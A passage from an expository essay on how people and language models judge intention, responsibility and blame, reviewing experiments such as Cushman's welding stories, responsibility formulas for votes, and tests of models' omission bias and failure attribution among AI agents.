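Fine-tuning widened the gap in all three models. It also raised their ratings for good side effects well above people's, so the models became more likely to call any foreseen effect intentional. Raimondi and colleagues think the asymmetry was already latent in the pretraining text and fine-tuning brought it out by rewarding consistent judgments that people like.

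A simpler explanation is that the pretrained models, which have had no training in answering questions, weren't really using the scale. If a model picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over forty stories would be about 5 and would vary by about 0.5 from run to run. The pretrained models' averages lay between 3.5 and 5.6 and varied by about 0.6. Gemma probably took some account of the stories, since its gap of 0.51 is unlikely to be chance, but a gap near zero may only mean that a model's numbers had little to do with the question.

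Researchers could settle this with a control that asks the pretrained models to rate how intentional it was when a man hit a target he aimed at, and when a man tripped and broke a vase. If a model gives both outcomes similar ratings, its small gap between harm and help is no evidence that it lacks the asymmetry.

### What the patch replaces

To find where the asymmetry arises, Raimondi and colleagues compared the models' hidden states for harmful and good side effects. In the fine-tuned models, the difference was largest in the middle and later layers. But they measured it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. Hidden states at that point would differ whenever the model was about to give different ratings, whatever the reason.

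They then tried an activation intervention called layer patching. They ran a story through the pretrained model and copied its hidden state at one layer into the same layer of the fine-tuned model, which then ran its remaining layers and gave a rating. They repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma.

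Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias sits in a small set of layers and that replacing one layer's activations with those of the pretrained model removes it. However, the hidden state at any layer depends on all the layers before it. Making this replacement at layer 15, for example, effectively joins the pretrained model's first 15 layers to the fine-tuned model's later ones. The result shows that the later layers don't produce the bias when given the pretrained model's hidden states, but it doesn't show that one layer contains the bias.

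Patching may have removed the model's ability to judge the story along with the bias in its judgment. A model that answers 5 to every question would also show no gap. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap that remained after patching each layer, but not the ratings that produced it. If patching removes only the bias, the patched model should still rate a deliberate killing near 10 and an accident near 0.

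They checked that the patched models could still do other tasks, using four standard tests, and the average scores changed little. Mistral's scores on two of the tests, though, changed a lot in opposite directions. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent, most of the way back to the pretrained model's 42.6. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 53.4 to 59.3, almost exactly the pretrained score. This suggests that patching undid much of the fine-tuning in general.

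Calling the gap a bias also assumes an answer to the dispute over whether the gap in people's judgments is an error. A model without the gap gives better answers if the critics are right that blame distorts people's judgments. But if Quillien and German are right that the gap follows from what "intentionally" means, a model that rates harm and help alike uses the word incorrectly.

The comparison with people is weak too. The human figures come from 22 participants who rated 20 of the 80 stories, and Raimondi and colleagues treat them only as a rough reference. The human gap also varies by story. It was about half the length of the scale for the chairman story in Many Labs 2, but less than a third among these 22 participants. It is therefore too early to say that Gemma exaggerates the human tendency or that Llama and Mistral understate it.

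In further tests, the two smallest models, with one and two billion parameters, had no gap between their harm and help ratings before fine-tuning, and gaps of 1.70 and 3.08 afterwards. In the largest, Gemma-2-27B, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07, with harm rated at 9.83 and help at 3.76 after fine-tuning. Larger Gemma models had larger gaps, but this was not true of the two Llama models. All these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which may judge Bill differently.

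## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Bill releases his gadget alone, so readers have only one person to judge. The artillery accident involved three people, and a vote in parliament can involve hundreds. In such cases, observers want to know how responsible each person is for the outcome, which they can't determine with a test that only shows whether an act was a cause.

### Counting the changes

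Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause to give a number between 0 and 1. They count how many other things would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on this one act. If k is the smallest such number, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act that was decisive as things stood has a k of 0, so it scores 1, while an act that wasn't a cause scores 0.

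Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have changed the outcome by switching sides, so each scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before one more switch could change the outcome. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. In general, k is the number of votes the winner got beyond what he needed.

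| Result | k | Score of each supporter | All supporters' scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The last column shows that the formula doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the agents. This seems right, because if two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, neither can claim only half the responsibility for the launch.

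When Suzy's and Billy's stones hit the bottle together, each child gets a responsibility score of 1/2, because either throw would have been decisive if the other child hadn't thrown. When Suzy's stone hits first, Billy scores 0, but Suzy's score depends on which alternatives we allow. If we can imagine that Billy throws and his stone doesn't hit, her throw is decisive and she scores 1. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, her throw is decisive only if we imagine him not throwing. That is one change, so she scores 1/2.

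The formula counts changes but ignores their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a voter who controls a block of 1,000 votes, which he may split, and an ally who has one vote. The ally scores 1/2 because a single change, splitting the block evenly, would make her vote decisive. Few people would consider her half as responsible as the voter who controls the block.

So far, we have assumed that whoever assigns responsibility knows all the facts, but the agents themselves often don't. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Before firing, though, each marksman's expected responsibility is 1/10, which Chockler and Halpern call the "degree of blame". They acknowledge that this measure leaves out intentions, which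 moral blame depends on.

### Close votes and crowded ones

In several experiments, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan found that people hold someone more responsible the closer that person's act came to being decisive, or pivotal. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern holds. They showed forty people the results of 27 votes by committees of five politicians and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how important one member's vote had been.

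Participants rated a decisive vote about 20 points more important than one that needed a single change to become decisive. But they also distinguished between votes that the formula treats alike. Every vote in favour was decisive both when a policy needed five votes and got all five and when it needed one and got one, yet people rated the lone vote about 22 points more important.

Langenhoff and colleagues therefore added a second factor, the number of people who contributed to the outcome. Pivotality alone correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, and the two factors together at 0.92. The number of contributors may also explain why bystanders feel less responsible in a crowd. If ten people watch someone drown, any one of them could have prevented the death, so each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, just as a single witness would.

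Pivotality also depends on how things turned out, whereas people seem to care how much a team needed someone beforehand. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan called this criticality. A team's only translator is critical before the work begins, while one of three translators isn't, even if the other two later fall ill and the team ends up depending on the third.

In a second experiment, 208 people rated how responsible committee members were for the results of 170 votes. Langenhoff and colleagues expected the ratings to depend on both how surprising and how important a member's vote was. They mention Christopher Suprun, a Republican elector from Texas who refused to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. If Trump had lost, Republicans would probably have held Suprun more responsible than a Democrat who cast the same vote. Participants likewise assigned more responsibility to members whose votes were surprising,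 given their party and how the others had voted.

Surprise added little to the fit, however. Pivotality and the number of contributors predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.76, and adding surprise raised this only to 0.77, although a statistical test favoured keeping it. Each extra contributor lowered a member's rating by nearly 6 points. A member whose vote was decisive was rated about 7 points higher than one whose vote would have been decisive if one other vote had changed. People also assigned more responsibility for passing a policy than for blocking one, perhaps because someone with no strong opinion can still vote "no".

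Two further experiments used policies that differed in how bad they were, such as changing the font of government documents and bringing back corporal punishment in schools. The importance of a vote mattered more when people judged how responsible a member was, while how surprising the vote was mattered more when they judged how wrong it was. This makes sense if a surprising vote reveals something about the person.

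### What a save reveals about the goalkeeper

An unexpected act doesn't always earn more credit. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues asked 83 people to judge either goalkeepers facing penalties or game-show contestants guessing where a two-coloured spinner would stop. All the players knew the odds, for example that a striker shoots to the right 80 per cent of the time.

In both games, players got more blame when they went against the odds and failed. Goalkeepers also got more credit for saving a shot on the unlikely side, but contestants got less credit for correctly guessing the unlikely colour.

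Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this by what each success suggests about the player. They assume three types. An average player follows the odds, a skilled player can sense what is about to happen, and an unskilled player tries to sense it but tends to get it wrong. All three sometimes choose at random. With the amount of randomness that best fitted the data, a shot to the 20 per cent side will find a skilled goalkeeper there with probability 0.818, an average one with probability 0.289 and an unskilled one with probability 0.182. If an observer initially thinks the three types equally likely, the probability that a goalkeeper who makes this save is skilled is

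0.818 / (0.818 + 0.289 + 0.182) ≈ 0.63

After a save on the 80 per cent side, it is only 0.48, since an average goalkeeper would often have been there too.

Now suppose the observer thinks nobody can foresee where a spinner will stop, so the contestant must be either average or unskilled. If these are equally likely at first, the probability that he is unskilled is 0.39 after a correct guess of the unlikely colour and 0.20 after a correct guess of the likely colour. Observers therefore expect less next time from a contestant who correctly guessed the unlikely colour, because he probably used a bad method.

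A second experiment supported this explanation. When Gerstenberg and colleagues told participants about the three types, including contestants who could foresee the spinner, about half of those judging the spinner game began to give more credit for unlikely guesses. These were the same participants who thought such guesses showed skill.

In a third experiment, gardeners chose between two fertilisers, and sometimes the flower would have done equally well or badly with either. People held a gardener more responsible when the choice had made a difference. Gerstenberg and colleagues predict responsibility by adding two factors: how much the act changes what observers expect of the person, and how close it came to being decisive. The factors carried equal weight in these experiments. In the committee votes, the change in expectations mattered far less, probably because observers learn little about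 a politician from one vote.

### Lifting a box together

People also consider how hard someone tried. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, use an invented game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's strength is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the share of that strength they use. They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

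In one example the box weighs 5, and the contestants fail because their forces add up to only 4.

| | Contestant A | Contestant B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 5 | 5 |
| Effort | 20% | 60% |
| Force | 1 | 3 |
| Effort needed to lift the box, if the other did the same as before | 40% | 80% |
| Share of possible higher efforts that would have been enough | 0.76 | 0.53 |

A tried less hard than B and could more easily have changed the result. Xiang and colleagues had earlier found that the model that best predicts people's judgments combines both facts. It averages a contestant's lack of effort with a counterfactual score, which is high if that contestant could easily have changed the result and the partner couldn't. A's lack of effort is 0.8 and A's counterfactual score is 0.62, so A's predicted blame is 0.71, compared with 0.39 for B. Across 55 such cases, the model's predictions correlated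 with people's judgments at 0.92 for blame after failures and 0.90 for credit after successes.

Because A and B are equally strong, the example can't show whether people care about effort or force. To separate the two, Xiang and colleagues used pairs who exerted the same force although one was stronger. If someone with a strength of 10 uses 30 per cent of it and someone with a strength of 5 uses 60 per cent, both exert a force of 3. People gave the weaker partner more credit and the stronger partner more blame. When partners tried equally hard, people judged them about equally, regardless of how much each had lifted.

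### The same boxes, judged by language models

Xiang and colleagues gave written versions of the 55 cases to three OpenAI models and asked them to rate each contestant from 0 to 10. They compared the answers with seven ways of judging. Three use a contestant's actual force, strength or effort, and three use what might have happened if this contestant, the partner or either of them had put in more or less effort. The seventh is the combined model that best fits people's judgments.

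The models' answers depended less on effort, and the force each partner exerted fitted them best overall. The models judged partners about equally when they exerted the same force. When partners tried equally hard, the models gave the stronger one more credit for a success and the weaker one more blame for a failure.

| Correlation of the model's answers with | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
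| People's answers, failures | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Force, failures | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| People's answers, successes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Force, successes | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

When the agents succeeded, all three models' answers were closer to people's answers than to what force alone predicts. The claim that the models judge by force therefore rests mainly on the failures.

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the test with ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Force again best fitted the judgments of seven of them, including all four of Meta's. Force and the combined model fitted the judgments of Alibaba's larger model about equally well, but neither accounted for its judgments of failures. None of the seven ways of judging fitted GPT-3.5 or Alibaba's smaller model. All ten models agreed closely with people about successes, and within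 each company's range, larger models tended to agree more with people about failures.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than the reverse. The task's arithmetic may also be part of the reason. After a success, the most a contestant could have taken away is the force they exerted, so a judge who looks only at force will often agree with one who imagines alternatives. After a failure, the most a contestant could have added is the strength they held back. The strong partner who exerted a force of 3 had 7 in reserve, and the weak one who exerted the same force had 2, but a judge who looks only at force can't distinguish them.

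These results don't show that the models lack a notion of effort. The prompts stated each contestant's effort as a percentage, and the models had to answer with a single number, without working through the case first. They could presumably have named the contestant who tried harder if asked, but they seem to have given effort too little weight. Similarly, other models judged Mary as if she had seen the mouldy crisps, even though they could identify that she hadn't. Force is also a reasonable measure of how much someone contributed, but a poor measure of blame, because it counts against a weak partner who tried as hard as they could. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest ones may judge the boxes differently.

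### Finding the agent that made a task fail

Assigning responsibility within a team has become a practical problem for software developers, who now give long tasks to groups of AI agents. One agent might plan, another search the web and a third write code. When the final answer is wrong, the developer wants to know which agent to fix.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 such systems, each labelled with the agent at fault and the step at which it made its "decisive error". Following the but-for test, an error is decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps changed accordingly. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. People tracing a harm tend to give later events more of the responsibility,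 but a developer has good reason to start with the earliest error.

Three experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours on the labels, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own. The task was harder still for GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. It found the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but with only 14.2 per cent accuracy, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. Reasoning models of the time did not do consistently better.

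Methods have improved since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model works backwards from the wrong answer, recording which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and for each the model judges whether correcting it would have made the task succeed.

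| Method | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF, an earlier 2026 method | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Only 58 of the failures come from the hand-built system, so the improvement over CHIEF in finding the faulty step there is a difference of two logs. Even the best method misses the faulty step in half the logs from generated systems and two-thirds of those from the hand-built one.

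The labels may cause some of these misses. If two agents make separate mistakes and either would spoil the answer, correcting one may not be enough. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each mistake a responsibility of 1/2, but only one can be the correct answer in a benchmark that accepts a single culprit. *DCFA* (2026) picks the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) instead looks for sets of repairs, which distinguish a failure that needs two repairs together from one that either of two repairs would fix. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the differing views of several experts.

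Another solution is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 such failures. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs where the error changed the outcome. They therefore know which step caused each failure, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test a model's diagnosis of a failure without using labels. They show the model a failed run by a single AI agent doing office work for an online shop, and the model names one step and an action to replace it. Five times, they restore the shop to its state before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue. To account for chance, they also restart the agent five times with its original action and subtract that success rate from the rate with the replacement.

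Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7's proposed repairs raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, the most of any of the 13 models tested. GPT-6 Astra's repairs raised it by 43 points, and those of Claude Fable 5.1, which ran below its highest reasoning setting, raised it by 36. The differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. If Canale and Soulis had instead scored models by how often they chose the same step as the others, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth.

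In one of the failed runs, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then usually succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34. The agent succeeded in three out of five runs with this change and in none without it. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of these repairs wrong.

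The step at which someone could have saved a run may not be the step at which it went wrong. This distinction hardly matters to a developer who only wants the task to succeed, but it matters a great deal to a court of inquiry, because the platoon leader chose the building, even though the soldier might have spared the workers by holding his fire.

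## From causing harm to deserving blame

A court of inquiry could establish that the platoon leader chose building A and the soldier fired on it, and still not know how much blame either man deserves. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) explain how people get from cause to blame. They call their explanation the Path Model because observers ask a series of questions, and each answer determines which question they ask next.

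### The path to blame

1. Observers notice an event that breaks a norm. In the artillery story, a shell injured people who were at work.
2. They look for an agent who caused it. If lightning had set off a stray shell, they might be sad or angry, but they would have nobody to blame.
3. They judge whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If the answer is yes, they consider the agent's reasons. An officer who shelled A because enemy guns were firing from it deserves little blame, while one who did it out of a grudge deserves a great deal.
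5. If the answer is no, they skip the reasons and consider whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity).

The general didn't know about the workers, so observers judging him skip from the third step to the fifth. A general presumably has a duty to make sure a target is empty, and he could have sent someone to look, so he deserves some blame. Capacity includes the ability to foresee the harm as well as the physical ability to stop it. If the workers had slipped in by a back door a minute before the strike, he could hardly have foreseen their injuries and would deserve less blame.

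People may disagree about whether the platoon leader injured the workers intentionally, as they do about the chairman who harmed the environment. On the Path Model, the platoon leader deserves a lot of blame either way. If he injured them intentionally, wanting to finish quickly is a poor reason. If he didn't, he still knew about the workers and could have picked B.

Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from anger and from judgments of wrongness. People can be angry at the weather, and they can call an act wrong without being able to explain why. Blame targets a person and can do real damage, so others expect the blamer to give grounds for it, such as what the agent knew, intended and could have prevented.

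Two older theories describe parts of this process. In Kelly Shaver's 1985 theory, observers check the agent's causal role, knowledge, intention, freedom from coercion and grasp of right and wrong, and then blame the agent only if they reject the agent's justification or excuse. In Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory, the most important factor is whether the agent could control the cause, and observers feel anger if they think so and sympathy if they don't.

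### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who defined intention by imagining alternatives, did the same for blameworthiness. They compare the agent's act with something else the agent could have done:

blameworthiness = [P(harm | act) − P(harm | alternative)] × (N − extra cost of alternative) / N

The probabilities are the ones the agent assigned before acting. If the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, the score is zero. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent. If the agent had several alternatives, the score is the highest that any of them gives.

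Suppose the platoon leader thinks the probability of injuring someone is 0.9 if he shells A and 0.1 if he shells B. Choosing B would delay him briefly, a disadvantage rated at 2, and N is 10. His score is 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64. If enemy guns were firing from A, the disadvantage of sparing it might be 8, and his score would fall to 0.8 × 2/10 = 0.16.

The general thinks there is only a 0.01 probability that an unchecked building has people in it. Checking would remove the risk and cost 1, so his score is 0.01 × 9/10, or 0.009. But if a careful general would have put the risk at 0.3, using that figure instead raises the score to 0.27. The difference is one way to measure his negligence.

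The formula includes only what the agent could expect when acting. An officer whose shell happens to miss everyone therefore gets the same score as one whose shell injures six people, though most people would blame the second officer more.

### What the harm adds

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) measured how much the harm matters. He wrote eight stories in eight versions each. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions vary whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Each participant read one version of every story and answered one type of question, and 160 people answered each type. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

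| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The harm hardly affected how wrong people thought the behaviour was, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire for all four questions. Cushman finds this intuitive because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake one believes is poisonous, even if one doesn't want to hurt them.

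Cushman's participants blamed Jenny when she tried to burn her partner's hand and failed, and they blamed her slightly when she burned it by accident. The first finding contradicts the earlier general view among psychologists in the tradition of Shaver and Weiner that someone who causes no harm gets no blame, whatever they wanted.

Cushman then changed the harmless versions so that the partner still lets go of Jenny's metal in time, but picks up another hot piece and gets burned by it. Jenny's behaviour was the same, yet people now blamed her much less. In this experiment, whether she caused the burn explained 56 per cent of the variation in judgments of blame but only 6 per cent of the variation in judgments of wrongness.

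In the last experiment, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing they will kill the rival. When the rival was unharmed, 19.5 per cent of people wanted no punishment for the runner, compared with 34.5 per cent when the rival happened to die from hazelnuts already in the salad. A repeat of the experiment found 16 and 45 per cent. Among people who did want to punish the runner, the sentences didn't reliably differ between the two versions.

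Cushman concludes that people judge harm by two competing processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for its cause, in this case the hazelnuts, and in the other, they start from the act and examine the agent's state of mind. The Path Model does not easily explain the leniency towards the runner, because under that model trying to poison someone is an intentional offence with a terrible reason, regardless of the hazelnuts. However, the hazelnut result comes from a single pair of stories.

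### Moral luck

Cushman's paper opens with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where people judge an agent partly by things the agent did not control.

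The outcome of an act can have a very large effect on how people judge it. In a 2022 study by Gavin Nobes and Justin Martin, people judged a driver who steered through a pile of leaves. Only 3.1 per cent wanted to send her to jail when the leaves hid sticks, compared with 79.8 per cent when the leaves hid two children.

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that much of this effect comes from what people infer about the agent. Most stories don't mention how careful the agent was, so readers guess this from the result. For example, they may think Jenny should have asked about gloves if she burns her partner by accident, but may not think of it if nobody gets hurt.

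To test this, Nobes and colleagues gave 300 people a story about a man called Garmess, who comes home to an empty house and hears noises upstairs. He sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and either shoots at it or swings a baseball bat, killing a man. The man turns out to be either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess had never met.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people gave Garmess two more points of punishment for killing the boyfriend, but they also considered him more negligent. In a statistical analysis, perceived negligence accounted for 1.66 of those two points, nearly all of the difference in wrongness, and more than all of the difference in blame. The remaining difference in punishment was too small to be reliable.

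A second experiment, with 241 people, sharpened the contrast by comparing a burglar who escaped unharmed with the boyfriend, who still died. In some versions Garmess had no weapon and only called out, which startled the man and made him fall downstairs. People judged Garmess mildly in these versions, and whether anyone died made no reliable difference. When he was armed, perceived negligence again explained much of the death's effect on blame, but the death also raised punishment directly. Most people punished him substantially only if he had been negligent and someone had died. Blame therefore followed much the same pattern as wrongness here, whereas in Cushman's experiments it was closer to punishment.

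People can often reasonably infer carelessness from harm, because careless people cause more accidents. This inference is harder to defend in Garmess's case. He would have fired at the same shadow whoever was standing there, so the victim's identity is no evidence of how careful Garmess was.

### Verdict first or evidence first?

Alicke would explain the negligence ratings differently. In his culpable control model, people blame Garmess in reaction to the boyfriend's death, then call him negligent to justify that blame. In the Path Model, they first decide how negligent he was and then blame him accordingly. Both models predict that blame and perceived negligence will rise together, so the statistical analysis can't distinguish between them.

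The unarmed Garmess is a better test. If a death triggers blame regardless of the agent's conduct, people should blame him more when the boyfriend dies, even if all he did was call out. Alicke and two colleagues found a small effect of this kind in 2004. Nobes and colleagues found none, even though their two outcomes differed far more. An earlier review of many experiments had also found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame.

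In 2019, Andrew Monroe and Malle tested whether people want to blame first by having them judge an agent, giving them more information and asking them again. If people do, they should readily accept damning information and resist excuses. But participants lowered their blame about as readily as they raised it, and changed it more when the new information was stronger. They did much the same when a second task took up some of their attention. However, they showed bias when judging members of a group they regarded as outsiders.

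Like that exception, the best evidence for Alicke's model concerns people whom observers have reason to dislike, such as the driver with the cocaine and the quarrelsome Melissa. The Path Model seems to describe how people usually judge a stranger, but it probably overstates how fairly they judge someone they already dislike.

### Where intentions matter less

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how widely people consider intentions when judging an act. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hits another person, poisons a well, takes a bag or breaks a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate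 or accidental, while others gave the person a motive for or against it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Overall, acting deliberately or having a motive multiplied the odds of a rating one point harsher by five. The odds rose 20-fold for theft and 7-fold for poisoning, but only 1.5-fold for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, in a region where some communities discourage speculation about other people's reasons.

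This doesn't show that the Himba and the Yasawans ignore intentions. With about 32 people per society, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Barrett and colleagues also found that people in all ten societies took intentions or excuses into account to some degree. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) adds that in some situations, people everywhere judge only by visible actions and outcomes, so societies may differ mainly in when they do so.

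Nobes and colleagues suggest another explanation. In the accidental version of the hitting story, a man at a crowded party trips and bruises a seated guest's eye. Yasawans may care about intentions as much as anyone, but consider a clumsy man as much at fault as a violent one. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how careless they thought the man was.

### Models that prefer to do nothing

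People tend to condemn a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, and also use the term for a preference for inaction in one's own choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models for this preference in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people, and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly.

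The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas too, while people showed neither. The version of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned for chat had the biases but the pretrained version didn't, which suggests that they come from fine-tuning. But as with the stories about Bill's gadget, a pretrained model may lack a bias only because it isn't really answering the question.

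Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models by asking about each dilemma in two ways. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver says so, and in the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Its answers seem to depend more on avoiding intervention than on what happens to the deer.

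| Model | Inaction both times | Intervention both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared by size, the larger model chose inaction less often. The percentages come from 218 especially contentious dilemmas. To select these, they had a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the cases where the philosophers disagreed. In a random sample from the full set of 657 dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction both times in only 8.3 per cent of cases and Grok 4.3 in 5.1 per cent.

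Asking eight of the models to think step by step cut their average rate of double inaction from 30 to 14 per cent. But the rate of double intervention rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent, so some of the inconsistency had only shifted from inaction to intervention. Having a model give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised double inaction to 40.4 per cent.

The earlier study makes a weakness in this test clear. "No" always means inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question will appear to have omission bias. Lee and colleagues could separate the two tendencies by also asking "Will you let your friend carry on?", where "yes" means inaction. They also didn't test people on the same dilemmas, so we can't tell from their results whether the newer models are still more biased than people.

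### How models weigh outcome and intention

A model's preference for inaction in its own choices doesn't show how it would judge Jenny or Garmess. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) comes closer, with questions about patients whose behaviour harms their health. Models judged the patients about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, but tended not to find them at fault or let the judgment affect their care. In the Path Model's terms, the models agreed with people about cause but not about blame. A hospital might well prefer models that avoid blame, but such models are poor predictors of what people will say.

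Models also respond to how a harm comes about. In *CORDA* (2026), they were more likely to follow a given set of priorities when this meant pulling a lever than when it meant harming someone more directly for a transplant. People draw a similar distinction, but the models may only have learned in fine-tuning to avoid anything that resembles violence. Models can share people's views of machines too. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 and people both blame driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm.

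How closely models match people depends on the experiment. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) found this in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, when they repeated eight human studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and two other models. The match can also depend on trivial details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers.

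These results show that models respond to some of the same factors as people, but not that they weigh outcome and intention as people do. Yu and colleagues asked 32 models directly about responsibility and blame, but a close comparison with Cushman's participants would require varying belief, desire and harm separately and asking one question about wrongness and another about blame. If a model weighs these factors as people do, a burned hand should change its rating of Jenny's blame much more than its rating of how wrongly she behaved. Such a test would need new stories, because Cushman put all 64 versions of his online in 2008 and models may have seen them in training.

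## Whether language models represent these notions internally

A model that assigns Jenny less blame when she doesn't expect the metal to burn her partner may be tracking her beliefs, or it may only have learned to associate phrases like "by accident" with milder judgments. Researchers examine the model's hidden states to find out which, but they first need a standard for distinguishing a state that represents something from one that merely correlates with it.

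### What would count

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. For a hidden state to represent whether an agent knew of a danger, it has to carry that information, which researchers can check with a probe. The model also has to use the information to reach its verdict. Finally, the state has to be capable of being wrong, so that the model could represent an agent as having known of a danger when he didn't, and blame him for it.

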